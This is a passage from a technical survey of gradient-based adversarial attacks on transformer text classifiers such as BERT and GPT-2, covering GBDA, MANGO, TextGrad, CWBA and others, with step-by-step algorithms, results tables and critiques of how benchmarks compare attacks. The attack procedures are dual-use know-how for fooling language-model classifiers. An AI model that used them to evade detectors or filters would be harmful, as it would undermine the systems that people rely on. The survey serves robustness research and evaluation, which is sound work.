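The final draws are necessary because the search minimised the loss on blends, and some real texts drawn from the same scores still get the correct label. If 5% of draws fooled the victim, the chance that at least one of 100 would do so is over 99%. A low adversarial accuracy therefore shows that most inputs had at least one adversarial text among their draws, but it is little evidence of whether a typical draw fools the victim.

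Facebook's code never adjusts the scores at the first and last positions. In BERT these positions hold special tokens, which the code removes before producing the text. In GPT-2 they hold ordinary tokens, which the search cannot use to fool the classifier. A final draw can still replace each of these with a random token, with a probability of 1.5% at the default starting score of 15. The code also cuts every input to 256 tokens, so the test covers only the opening of longer film reviews.

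### Results on three transformers

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test inputs per task on GPT-2, BERT and the English-German version of XLM, a multilingual transformer. Besides the datasets introduced earlier, they used DBPedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries by category. The table gives figures from the EMNLP version of the paper: accuracy before and after the attack, in per cent, and the USE similarity of the altered texts for BERT.

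| Task | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT | USE similarity (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2 to 5.2 | 99.1 to 7.6 | 99.2 to 7.1 | 0.80 |
| AG News | 94.8 to 6.6 | 94.4 to 5.4 | 95.1 to 3.5 | 0.80 |
| Yelp | 97.8 to 2.9 | 96.3 to 3.4 | 97.3 to 4.4 | 0.94 |
| IMDB | 93.8 to 7.6 | 87.6 to 0.1 | 93.0 to 1.8 | 0.96 |
| MNLI, second sentence altered | 81.7 to 2.8 | 76.9 to 5.4 | 84.6 to 5.5 | 0.82 |
| MNLI, first sentence altered | 81.7 to 11.0 | 76.9 to 13.1 | 84.6 to 11.3 | 0.86 |

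On all three architectures, the attack reduced accuracy below 10% in every test except those that altered the first sentence of MNLI pairs. The second sentence is the claim the classifier has to judge, so changing one of its words can easily change the relation between the two. The correct label may change too, as with "no" and "varying" in the pesticide example, so some of the difference between the last two rows may come from invalid examples.

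The preprint reported that GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%, which the final version revised to 3.5%. Either figure gives a success rate above 96%. Other results changed more. For XLM on MNLI, with the second sentence altered, adversarial accuracy rose from 1.3% in the preprint to 5.4% in the final version, and USE similarity rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Guo and colleagues don't explain the changes, but a stronger similarity penalty would have this effect. Because adversarial accuracy depends on how GBDA's penalties are set, a comparison with another attack should also include similarity.

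### Sampling against other classifiers

An attacker can sample as many different texts as they want from the optimised scores, which suits transfer attacks. Guo and colleagues optimised the scores on GPT-2 and then tested up to 1,000 samples per input on BERT. The models' different vocabularies cause no difficulty at this stage because BERT receives ordinary text and tokenises it itself.

| Task | White-box on BERT | USE similarity | GPT-2 to BERT | USE similarity | Average queries |
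|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 3.5% | 0.80 | 8.8% | 0.69 | 107 |
| Yelp | 4.4% | 0.94 | 2.6% | 0.83 | 43 |
| IMDB | 1.8% | 0.96 | 8.5% | 0.92 | 116 |
| MNLI, second sentence altered | 5.5% | 0.82 | 2.3% | 0.75 | 37 |
| MNLI, first sentence altered | 11.3% | 0.86 | 10.8% | 0.79 | 133 |

On Yelp and MNLI, the transfer attack lowered accuracy more than the attack with BERT's own gradients did, but it had ten times as many draws and changed the texts more, as the lower similarities show. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-2's gradients are better for attacking BERT. Guo and colleagues also varied $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 10 and 50 in transfer attacks on AG News, and found that weaker penalties produced texts that transferred with fewer queries.

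The number of queries needed varied widely between inputs. On AG News, the classifier still labelled 8.8% of inputs correctly after 1,000 draws. If the average of 107 queries includes these inputs, they account for about 88 of the 107, and the remaining inputs needed only about 21 each on average. Most texts were therefore misclassified after few draws, and an attacker could stop well before 1,000 with little loss in success rate.

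The same GPT-2 scores also worked on other transformers, reducing accuracy on IMDB to 13.1% for ALBERT, 17.4% for RoBERTa and 12.1% for XLNet, compared with 8.5% for BERT. Guo and colleagues conclude that the distribution captures weaknesses common to many transformers. That is plausible, but part of the effect could come from texts whose correct label has changed, since any good classifier would change its prediction for those. They did not ask people to relabel the transferred texts.

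Guo and colleagues also tested the attack without access to the victim's training data. They optimised the scores on a sentiment classifier trained on either IMDB or Yelp reviews and attacked a classifier trained on the other set. With scores from an IMDB classifier of the same architecture, accuracy on Yelp fell from 97.3% to 19.3% for BERT and from 97.8% to 22.1% for GPT-2. In the other direction, accuracy on IMDB fell to 15.4% for BERT and 3.2% for GPT-2. When the scores came from a GPT-2 classifier trained on the other dataset, BERT's accuracy fell to 26.1% on Yelp and 11.1% on IMDB. The attack is weaker under these conditions but still changes most labels, provided the attacker can submit hundreds of texts for the difficult inputs.

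### Fluency and human detection

To show the effect of the fluency penalty, Guo and colleagues removed it and kept all other settings the same. They printed two examples, using the news stories mentioned earlier about personal computers and Turkey's accession talks. Without the penalty, the personal computer story contained the phrase "worldwide pensions expected to doublearound about 1.3 billion audits investors". The penalty discourages both unlikely words and fragments that do not join into words.

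The fluent versions sometimes changed facts that the garbled ones kept. "Personal computers" became "personal consumers", and "negotiations with Turkey" became talks with Barcelona. Guo and colleagues give no average perplexity or adversarial accuracy for the attack without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on the success rate is unknown.

In the EMNLP version's human evaluation, crowd workers saw an original text and an altered one, and had less than ten seconds to choose the altered one. The originals came from Yelp, and the altered texts came from GBDA or BAE attacks on BERT. Workers needed more than 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate above 98% and correct answers to three practice examples.

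Across more than 3,000 judgements, annotators identified BAE's texts 78.04% of the time and GBDA's 76.06%, where guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence for Guo and colleagues' description of GBDA as slightly less perceptible. If each attack had about half of the judgements, a two-point gap would arise by chance about one time in five. The better argument for GBDA is that it was about as detectable as BAE but reduced the classifier's accuracy much further, to 4.4% rather than 12.0%.

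The test measured only whether people could detect the changes. Participants did not judge whether a review was still positive or negative, so the results cannot show how many of the adversarial examples were valid. The test also had a time limit, and people with longer to read might detect more of the changes.

### What limits the attack

GBDA can only replace tokens because its matrix has a fixed number of rows, each tied to one position. Inserting a token would add a row and shift every later position, a change that the gradient for the existing scores doesn't describe. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses GBDA as a white-box baseline for models that mark the part of an image a question refers to, but notes that replacing single tokens limits the variety of paraphrases.

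The search also has far more parameters than most attacks need, since replacing a few tokens is often enough to change the label. For a 43-token text and GPT-2's vocabulary, the matrix has 43 × 50,257 = 2,161,051 entries. For a 256-token review, it has almost 13 million. Each of the ten blends needs a matrix of the same size, so memory use grows quickly with length. Guo and colleagues suggest that later work could reduce the number of parameters without weakening the attack.

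Re-tokenization can also undo part of the optimisation, as in the earlier example of "juicy". Guo and colleagues call such cases rare, but an error rate of about 2% of tokens means an average of almost one changed token per draw in a 43-token text, so the share of affected texts could be much larger than 2%. Guo and colleagues suggest drawing new samples until re-tokenization leaves the tokens unchanged.

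The 2% figure may be too high because of two mistakes in Facebook's code. For BERT, the code compares the drawn tokens with a re-tokenized sequence that includes two added special tokens, and counts both as errors. On MNLI, it compares the re-tokenized sequence with the original text's tokens, so it also counts the attack's replacements as errors. Neither mistake affects the reported adversarial accuracy, which depends only on the victim model's label for the re-tokenized text.

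Each blend needs a forward and a backward pass through both the victim classifier and the language model. With ten blends and 100 steps, the attack runs 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through each network before it produces any real text. Guo and colleagues report that the attack takes about 20 seconds per example, similar to BERT-Attack, because the gradient makes the search more efficient. A test on 1,000 inputs therefore takes about five and a half hours, which is practical for evaluating a finished classifier but slow for creating new adversarial examples throughout training.

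## Projecting back to tokens and choosing which positions to edit

Most later attacks search over fewer variables than GBDA. Some move embeddings or choose from a short list of candidates, and some use the gradient to decide which positions to edit. They project back to real tokens after each step, one position at a time, or only at the end.

### Penalising changed positions

Sadrizadeh and colleagues went back to moving the embeddings themselves. Their attack adds a perturbation $r_i$ to the embedding at each position and minimises

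$$-L(e+r,\,y)+\alpha\sum_i\|r_i\|_2 ,$$

where $L$ is the victim's cross-entropy loss, $e$ contains the original embeddings, and each $e_i+r_i$ must be the embedding of a real token. For a 43-token text and the smallest GPT-2, the search has 43 × 768 = 33,024 variables, about 65 times fewer than GBDA's. It also needs no language model, because neither term measures fluency.

The penalty is the group lasso that Seq2Sick used to leave most words unchanged. The resulting $r$ is "block-sparse", meaning that its non-zero entries all belong to a few tokens.

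The attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original embeddings with a high value of $\alpha$.
2. Take a gradient step on all the embeddings.
3. At each position, find the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the moved embedding.
4. If the resulting text is new, store it in a buffer and continue from its tokens' embeddings. If it is already in the buffer, continue from the moved embeddings instead.
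5. Stop when a text fools the victim. If none does within a set number of steps, lower $\alpha$ and try again.

The buffer prevents the stalling that affects Seq2Sick. Suppose the original token's embedding is (1, 0), another token's is (0.6, 0.8), and each gradient step adds (0, 0.2). One step leads to (1, 0.2), which is still closest in direction to the original token. A search that projected after every step would return to (1, 0) and repeat the same step forever. With the buffer, the original text is stored the first time the search returns to it, and later steps add up. Three more steps lead to (1, 0.6), where the other token has the higher cosine similarity, 0.93 against 0.86. The same rule gets the search out of a cycle between two texts.

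The published pseudocode has two errors that a reimplementation needs to fix. The formula for step 3 picks the token with the lowest cosine similarity, but the correct choice, described in the paper's text, is the highest. The step counter also doesn't reset when $\alpha$ falls, so a search that uses all its steps at the first value never reaches the lower ones.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2 classifiers and compared their results with those published for GBDA. The table shows adversarial accuracy, with USE similarity in brackets. The MNLI row labels are the ones used in their paper.

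| Task | Block-sparse attack | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.4% (0.87) | 6.6% (0.90) |
| Yelp | 1.8% (0.87) | 2.9% (0.94) |
| MNLI, first sentence altered | 3.0% (0.85) | 2.8% (0.82) |
| MNLI, second sentence altered | 1.3% (0.82) | 11.0% (0.88) |

In every row where the block-sparse attack reduced accuracy more than GBDA did, it also changed the text more, judging by similarity. The AG News result is still fairly convincing, since accuracy was six points lower and similarity was 0.03 lower. On Yelp, accuracy was one point lower and similarity was 0.07 lower, and GBDA might have matched that accuracy with a weaker similarity penalty.

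The MNLI rows probably contain a labelling error, because GBDA's two figures are the reverse of those that Guo and colleagues published. If only GBDA's figures are swapped, the block-sparse attack was stronger on both sentences. On the second sentence, it reduced accuracy to 1.3%, compared with 2.8% for GBDA, at the same similarity of 0.82.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues found on AG News that a higher $\alpha$ makes the attack change fewer tokens but succeed less often. They therefore start $\alpha$ at $10/n$ and lower it to $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. They don't report perplexity, which matters because nothing in the objective discourages unlikely words.

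### Decoding with a language model

A nearest-token search treats each position separately, so it can choose a replacement that is implausible next to its neighbours. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes T-PGD, which also takes gradient steps in embedding space but uses a masked language model to return to text. The altered embeddings pass through the masked language model's layers, and its output layer scores every vocabulary token at each position. Those layers combine information from the whole text, so the choice of token depends on its context. A reconstruction loss discourages changes that would make the decoded text too different from the original.

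Yuan and colleagues report that T-PGD produced more fluent and grammatical texts than strong baselines. However, their experiments were transfer attacks, which used gradients from a local BERT model instead of the victim's. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-generated text, therefore lists T-PGD as a black-box attack that makes no queries. Yuan and colleagues' results are thus poor evidence of how strong T-PGD would be with the victim's own gradients.

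### Fixing one token at a time

An attack that optimises blends of tokens can lose much of its progress when it replaces them all with real tokens at once. Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, propose fixing one position, letting the others adjust, and then fixing the next. Their attack, MANGO, uses GBDA's probabilities and the same three loss terms, but without random noise. It repeats these steps:

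1. Optimise the probabilities at all positions that are not yet fixed.
2. Pick the position with the highest entropy, which means the one where the probability is spread most evenly over different tokens.
3. Choose up to five candidate tokens for that position and measure the loss with each one in place.
4. Fix the position to the best candidate, reset the optimiser and return to step 1.

Starting with the most uncertain position leaves more positions free to compensate for the change. Fixing a position to one token can move the embedding a long way if its probability was split 40%, 30% and 30% between three tokens, but barely changes it if one token already had 98%. In a small test on ten IMDB reviews, this order gave a lower final loss than starting with the most certain position.

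For step 3, MANGO scores each token by averaging its current probability with a cosine similarity. The cosine measures how closely a move from the current probabilities to one that puts all the probability on that token matches the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The probability is higher for tokens that need only a short move, and the cosine is higher for moves that should lower the loss according to the gradient. This partly corrects HotFlip's tendency to choose distant tokens, and measuring the real loss of the shortlisted candidates is a further check.

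Gaiński and Bałazy attacked BERT on 1,000 training texts per task. They also tested a "naive" version of MANGO that fixes all tokens at once. The table gives adversarial accuracy for the three methods and USE similarity for GBDA and MANGO.

| Task | Naive | GBDA | MANGO | Similarity, GBDA | Similarity, MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
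| Yelp | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MNLI, first sentence | 31.6% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| MNLI, second sentence | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On nine IMDB reviews, the naive version reached the lowest loss of the three methods during optimisation, but its loss rose sharply when real tokens replaced the blends. GBDA's noise kept this rise much smaller, and MANGO finished with the lowest loss on real text.

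The comparison with GBDA is less clear because Gaiński and Bałazy gave the original tokens a starting score of 10, while Guo and colleagues used 12 or 15. With BERT's vocabulary, a score of 10 gives each original token a probability of only about 42%, so most tokens in GBDA's initial texts would be random. This may partly explain why GBDA's similarity on AG News was 0.72 here and 0.80 in the original paper. MANGO had the same starting score, but it could correct for each token choice as it made it.

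Four printed examples are another reason for caution about the success rates. Gaiński and Bałazy drew them at random from texts that scored above 0.9 on USE similarity, so they are more representative than hand-picked ones. In one MNLI example, the first sentence mentions houses filled with embroidery, and the attack changed the second from "there is no embroidery in the houses" to "there is no erosion in the ruins". BERT's prediction changed from contradiction to neutral, which is correct for the new sentence. The new prediction is also correct in the other MNLI example. In a news story about Brazil, the attack changed "bankruptcy laws" to "elections laws", which made world news a reasonable label instead of business.

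Gray MANGO, a variant, estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the scores and observing how the loss changes. On AG News it reduced the victim's accuracy to 9.7%, while the white-box version reduced it to 2.7%. Gray MANGO also had a much lower similarity (0.57) and used about seven times as many queries. Some other settings differed, but the gap suggests that exact gradients help the search even when the attack can run the victim thousands of times.

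### Choosing positions and tokens together

Many attacks first rank words by importance and then look for replacements in that order. This can waste edits. Suppose that deleting "terrible" from a review lowers the classifier's confidence by 30 percentage points, but the best permitted replacement, "awful", lowers it by only 2. Deleting "plot" lowers confidence by 5 points, but replacing it with "story" lowers confidence by 15. An attack limited to one edit should choose "plot", although a ranking by deletion puts "terrible" first. The best position can also change after another edit.

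Hou and colleagues designed TextGrad to choose positions and replacements together. Each position $i$ has a variable $z_i$, which is 1 if the attack edits it and 0 otherwise. Each candidate $j$ at that position has a variable $u_{ij}$, which is 1 for the chosen replacement and 0 for the others. The embedding at position $i$ is then

$$(1-z_i)\,e_{\text{original}}+z_i\sum_j u_{ij}\,e_{ij} .$$

During the search, the attack replaces these yes-or-no variables with probabilities. With 50 candidates per position, a 43-token text needs 43 × 51 = 2,193 of them, compared with about 1.3 million for GBDA on BERT. The procedure is:

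1. Run a masked language model once on the original text and keep the tokens it finds most probable at each position. Remove word fragments, very common words and listed antonyms of the original word.
2. Draw 20 sets of edits from the current probabilities, so that the victim receives 20 texts made of real tokens.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each text and average the 20 gradients.
4. Update the probabilities and project them back to permitted values.
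5. After 20 rounds, draw 20 final texts. Of those that fool the victim, keep the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2.
6. If none of them fools the victim, restart with different initial probabilities, up to ten times.

The chain rule shows how the two choices interact. With $g_i$ for the gradient at position $i$, and candidate $c$ drawn as the replacement,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=(e_{ic}-e_{\text{original}})\cdot g_i ,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ij}}=z_i\,e_{ij}\cdot g_i .$$

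The left-hand formula is HotFlip's estimate for the proposed swap, so the value of editing a position depends on which replacement the attack has sampled. The right-hand formula is zero unless the attack has sampled that position for editing. Averaging over many samples therefore gives the search information about more combinations of positions and replacements, and also makes the gradient less noisy.

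The projection in step 4 keeps each edit probability between 0 and 1 and their sum no higher than the budget $k$. If the sum is too high, the attack subtracts the same number from every probability and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the sum is exactly $k$. With a budget of one edit and values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, it subtracts 0.25 and gets 0.65, 0.35 and 0. A similar subtraction makes the candidate probabilities at each position add up to 1.

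The budget limits the average number of edits rather than the number in each draw. In this example, about 23% of draws would edit both remaining positions, so anyone who needs a strict limit should also check the final text.

TextGrad combines a fluency penalty with the margin loss, setting $\kappa$ to zero. For each edit, the penalty adds the increase in the masked language model's loss when the candidate replaces the original token. Because the penalty scores each replacement separately, it may fail to penalize two words that are each plausible alone but clash together.

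Hou and colleagues ran a greedy search with the same candidate lists as TextGrad, but they did not test joint selection on its own. They also removed TextGrad's restarts and then its sampling. The table shows attack success rates against BERT, in per cent. RTE is another entailment dataset, and in QNLI the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Task | Full TextGrad | No restarts | No restarts or sampling | Greedy search |
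|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.5 | 90.3 | 78.3 | 87.8 |
| MNLI | 94.1 | 91.9 | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| RTE | 71.9 | 67.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| QNLI | 70.5 | 65.3 | 55.1 | 68.0 |
| AG News | 74.5 | 68.9 | 54.2 | 60.4 |

Without restarts, TextGrad did better than the greedy search on four of the five tasks, which supports choosing positions and tokens together. Without both restarts and sampling, it did worse than the greedy search on all five. Joint selection therefore seems to help only if the search also projects back to real tokens well.

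Four people labelled 100 of TextGrad's successful adversarial texts from SST-2, and on average judged that only 43.5% kept their original sentiment. Many changes of meaning evidently got past the antonym filter and the fluency penalty.

### Changing characters through word pieces

BERT receives word pieces, so an attacker cannot compute a gradient for each character as HotFlip did. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, get around this by replacing pieces inside a word, which produces a typo. Their attack, CWBA, also begins by choosing positions:

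1. Rank the words by the length of the loss gradient at their embeddings, averaging over the pieces of longer words. Select the top two.
2. Split each selected word into at least three pieces. Make the first and last as long as possible, and leave the middle open to change.
3. Optimise probabilities over replacements for the middle pieces with Gumbel-softmax, as GBDA does for whole texts.
4. Draw real pieces, join them into words and test the text on the victim.
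5. If the attack fails, add the next word in the ranking and start again, up to 15 words.

The unusual split in step 2 approximates how the tokenizer will split a misspelled word. The tokenizer keeps "boston" as one token but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on". If the attack splits the word in a similar way from the start, the pieces it optimises are more likely to match those the victim receives.

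CWBA applies the margin loss to both the blend and the single most probable piece, so real tokens have some influence on the search before the final draw. Two penalties keep the typos small. One compares images of the old and new pieces, using vectors from an image-recognition network, to favour replacements that look alike, such as "11" for "ll". The other discourages changes in length. In one AG News story, changing "economy" to "econ0my" moved the prediction from business to science.

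On BERT, Liu and colleagues report 3.2% adversarial accuracy for AG News and 4.0% for Yelp, close to GBDA's results. Their typo attack changed much less text, averaging a total edit distance of 17.3 characters on AG News compared with 76.3 for GBDA. The attack was much weaker when it picked words at random instead of using the gradient, with adversarial accuracy on AG News rising from 3.2% to 54.2%.

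The tokenizer still split 31.2% of the altered words into different tokens than the attack had chosen, but this caused only 3% of attacks to fail. People classified 90.3% of the original AG News texts correctly and 80.8% of those with typos, a larger drop than the two points for HotFlip's character edits. They noticed most of the changed words and could usually correct them.

### Recent white-box attacks and their cost

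A2T, which Yoo and Qi introduced in 2021 for adversarial training, uses the gradient only to rank words, as TextBugger does. *WADBERT* (2026) used a version of A2T with candidates from a masked language model to test a detector of malicious web requests. This version succeeded more often than four query-based attacks on both datasets. But an altered request may be invalid or no longer carry out its attack, so some of these successes may be harmless in practice. *Breaking BERT* (2025) uses gradients to push a Twitter sentiment classifier towards a chosen wrong label.

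Published query counts don't reliably show how much computation these methods use. For GBDA on AG News, Liu and colleagues give 5.8 queries per text, while Gaiński and Bałazy give 1,098. The lower figure appears to leave out the passes through the victim model during optimisation, which account for most of the computation. Running time is a better measure when the hardware is the same. In Hou and colleagues' tests on SST-2, TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per text and GBDA took 11.44.

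None of the attacks in the table can insert or delete whole words.

| Attack | Search variable | Return to tokens | Edits allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Probabilities over the whole vocabulary | Random draws after the search | Any token replacement, limited by penalties | 1,000 forward and backward passes through both the victim and a language model |
| Block-sparse attack | Embeddings | Highest cosine similarity after each step, with a buffer | Any token replacement, limited by a penalty on changed positions | One gradient per step, no language model; running time not reported |
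| T-PGD | Embeddings | Output layer of a masked language model | Token replacements, limited by a reconstruction loss | Gradients from a local model; no victim queries in the transfer setting |
| MANGO | Probabilities over the whole vocabulary | One position at a time, with further optimisation after each | Any token replacement, limited by penalties | 258 to 1,647 queries on average, rising with text length |
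| TextGrad | Probabilities for positions and listed candidates | Random draws throughout the search | Listed candidates, up to 25% of the word count | 400 gradients per start, up to ten restarts |
| CWBA | Probabilities for the middle pieces of selected words | Draws after each optimisation | Typos in 2 to 15 words | Up to 300 steps for each number of words tried |
| A2T | Order of words to edit | Tests real replacements directly | Similar words or words that fit the context | Gradients for ranking, plus a forward pass for each text tested |

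## Judging the result and comparing it with query-based attacks

Someone who has a victim model's weights can also run any attack that needs only its scores. A white-box attack is therefore worth its extra computation only if it finds more errors than query-based attacks under the same rules. If it finds fewer, it has probably failed, even if its success rate is high. The query-based attacks usually used for this comparison are TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE.

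### Three query-based attacks

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and keeps those with the same part of speech. It then discards any candidate that brings the text's USE similarity to the original below a threshold. If any remaining candidates change the label, the attack picks the one with the highest similarity. Otherwise, it picks the one that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves to the next word.

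*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its candidates from BERT instead. It ranks words by masking each one, then runs an ordinary BERT once over the unmasked text and keeps the most probable tokens at each position. Leaving the words visible helps preserve meaning, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT might give "dog" just as high a probability. For a word made of three pieces with 48 candidates each, the attack has 110,592 combinations to score.

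BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), also uses a masked language model and, as *Breaking BERT* notes, can insert tokens as well as replace them. It tends to score well on similarity but reduces the classifier's accuracy less. In the comparison in the GBDA paper by Guo and colleagues, BAE left BERT with 24.0% accuracy on IMDB at a USE similarity of 0.95, while BERT-Attack left it with 11.4% at 0.86.

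On AG News, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, using an average of 357 queries per text and changing 22.0% of the words. BERT-Attack reduced it to 10.6% with 213 queries and 15.4% of the words changed. Jin and colleagues point out that an attacker with gradients could easily rank the words by importance, but ranking takes only about one query per word, or 43 of TextFooler's 357 on an average AG News story. Most of the queries test replacements, so a white-box attacker has more to gain from choosing replacements well than from ranking words.

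The word ranking still has a large effect on the result. On MNLI, Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 7.9% when BERT-Attack started with the most important words, 20.2% when it used a random order, and 27.2% when it started with the least important.

### TextGrad's benchmark

Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with GBDA, HotFlip and several query-based attacks on five tasks. They attacked BERT and larger versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT. Attacks could change at most 25% of the words in a text, except for GBDA, which was limited only by its penalties. In entailment tasks, attacks could change only the second sentence. Query-based attacks could send up to 2,000 queries per text.

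The query-based attacks included BBA, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2022. BBA uses Bayesian optimisation, fitting a statistical model to the scores it has already received and using that model to choose which text to try next. In this benchmark, it used TextFooler's method to generate candidates.

The table gives success rates against BERT in per cent, and the average time per text on SST-2.

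| Attack | Access | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | AG News | Time, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | scores | 82.8 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 53.6 | 59.4 | 1.03 s |
| BERT-Attack | scores | 86.4 | 88.8 | 64.6 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 1.69 s |
| BAE | scores | 86.6 | 87.0 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 68.0 | 1.15 s |
| BBA | scores | 86.0 | 82.9 | 60.7 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 9.41 s |
| HotFlip | gradients | 56.1 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 48.1 | 49.3 | not given |
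| GBDA | gradients | 85.7 | 93.4 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 70.3 | 11.44 s |
| TextGrad | gradients | 93.5 | 94.1 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 3.65 s |

Gradient-based attacks were not always stronger than query-based ones. HotFlip had the lowest success rate on every task, and GBDA did slightly worse than BAE on SST-2 while taking ten times as long. TextGrad had the highest success rate on four tasks. On AG News, BBA beat TextGrad by only 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to matter, but its texts were much more fluent as measured by perplexity (147 against 303).

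Hou and colleagues say TextGrad leads by at least 3% in nearly all settings. That is true for RoBERTa and ALBERT, where it led the next best attack by 4 to 12 points, but those comparisons omit GBDA because its released code lacks a language model with a matching vocabulary. On BERT, where GBDA was tested, it came second on MNLI and RTE, and TextGrad's lead on MNLI was only 0.7 points. The RTE result also comes from few examples. Every rate for BERT on RTE except GBDA's is a multiple of 1/178, so the attacks probably ran on 178 sentence pairs. TextGrad's lead over GBDA would then be six or seven pairs.

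Hou and colleagues, who developed TextGrad, ran this test, and some of their choices favour it. They used restarts, without which TextGrad would have fallen behind both BBA and GBDA on AG News. They also compared the attacks' fluency by perplexity under the largest GPT-2, while TextGrad picks its final text by perplexity under GPT-2. Its low perplexity therefore partly results from selecting texts by nearly the same measure.

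The limit on edits affected success rates more than the choice of attack did. On SST-2, raising the limit from 15% to 25% of the words (from three to five changes in a 20-word sentence) increased the success rate of each attack tested by 14 to 20 points. TextGrad succeeded on 77.7% of texts with a 15% limit and BAE on 86.6% with a 25% limit, so TextGrad would look weaker if the difference in limits were ignored.

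TextGrad's advantage was clearest when it could change very few words. With a 5% limit, or one word in a 20-word sentence, it changed the label of 31.6% of texts, compared with 20.1% for BAE. A greedy search using TextGrad's candidate lists changed 18.0%, which further supports choosing the position and replacement together.

### The same attack under different rules

Published success rates for the same attack, task and type of model can differ by more than 30 percentage points. The table compares success rates against BERT, in percent, from Hou and colleagues' benchmark with rates calculated from other papers. The comparison rates for TextFooler and BERT-Attack come from Li and colleagues, those for BAE and GBDA from Guo and colleagues, and those for HotFlip from Guo, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced VL-Attack.

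| Attack | AG News, other paper | AG News, Hou and colleagues | MNLI, other paper | MNLI, Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 86.7 | 59.4 | 88.7 | 74.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 88.7 | 62.4 | 90.7 | 88.8 |
| BAE | 86.3 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| GBDA | 96.3 | 70.3 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| HotFlip | not tested | 49.3 | 90.6 | 54.4 |

HotFlip's two results on MNLI differ by 36 points. In VL-Attack's test, HotFlip reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 8.0%, with a limit of 30% of the word pieces and a minimum USE similarity of 0.5. The higher limit can explain only a small part of the difference, because HotFlip gained four points when Hou and colleagues raised their limit from 25% to 30% on SST-2.

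The candidate sets probably matter more. Hou and colleagues gave HotFlip up to 50 candidates per position from a masked language model, the same lists that TextGrad used. Guo, Zhang and colleagues adapted published code for the word-level attack, which may not have used such short lists. A larger set offers more possible substitutions, including more that change the meaning, and a USE threshold of 0.5 excludes few of them. HotFlip's texts in that test had an average similarity of 0.61.

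Another difference makes the gap harder to explain. The MNLI figures that Guo, Zhang and colleagues give for TextFooler and BERT-Attack are averages over attacks on the first and second sentences. If HotFlip's figure is also an average, it includes the first sentence, which is usually harder to attack, so HotFlip's success rate on the second sentence alone would probably be higher than 90.6%.

The two sources agree on GBDA's results for MNLI but differ by 26 points on AG News, although Hou and colleagues tested GBDA without the 25% limit. The similarity penalty may partly explain the gap. Hou and colleagues set its weight to 50 for MNLI and to 200 for AG News, the top of the range that Guo and colleagues searched, because lower values produced poor texts. With a higher weight, the attack fails more often instead of changing the text further.

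But TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which don't have this penalty, also did 26 to 27 points worse on AG News in Hou and colleagues' benchmark, almost the same drop as GBDA's. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned their own BERT classifiers, and the one for AG News may have been harder to attack. The 25% limit may also explain much of TextFooler's drop, since TextFooler had previously changed 22% of the words on average, and therefore more than 25% in many texts. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

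The rules can also reverse a ranking. On MNLI, TextFooler beat BAE by 19 points in the earlier results but lost to it by 12 in the benchmark. The second sentences in MNLI average about 11 words, and a 25% limit allows only two changes in a sentence of that length, which would hurt TextFooler. BAE may have gained from a looser similarity rule. Its texts averaged 0.88 similarity in the earlier test, which suggests a strict threshold, but the settings Hou and colleagues list for BAE do not include one.

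Copied figures also make the attacks harder to compare. Guo and colleagues say in their preprint that all the competing attacks ran on classifiers from the TextAttack library. But their BERT-Attack figures, including query counts and similarities, exactly match those of Li and colleagues on every shared task, so they were probably copied. The AG News classifier's accuracy before the attack was 95.1% in the preprint and 94.2% in Li and colleagues' paper. GBDA and BERT-Attack were therefore probably tested on different classifiers, and the difference in adversarial accuracy (3.5% for GBDA and 10.6% for BERT-Attack) may not be due to the attacks alone. Guo, Zhang and colleagues state that they copied their figures for TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

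A researcher testing a new attack should therefore rerun the older ones on the same classifier, with the same texts, edit limit and similarity threshold. The candidate set should also be the same, unless the test is comparing candidate sets. If these settings can't be matched, as with an attack that uses only penalties, plotting success against similarity for several penalty weights is more informative than a single success rate.

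### When the attack fails but the model is not robust

A low success rate can mean that the classifier resists changes to its input or that the search missed changes that would fool it. Hou and colleagues' tests on specially trained classifiers include clear examples of failed searches. The table shows success rates on SST-2, in per cent, for BERT with standard training and with FreeLB and ASCC, two kinds of training on perturbed embeddings.

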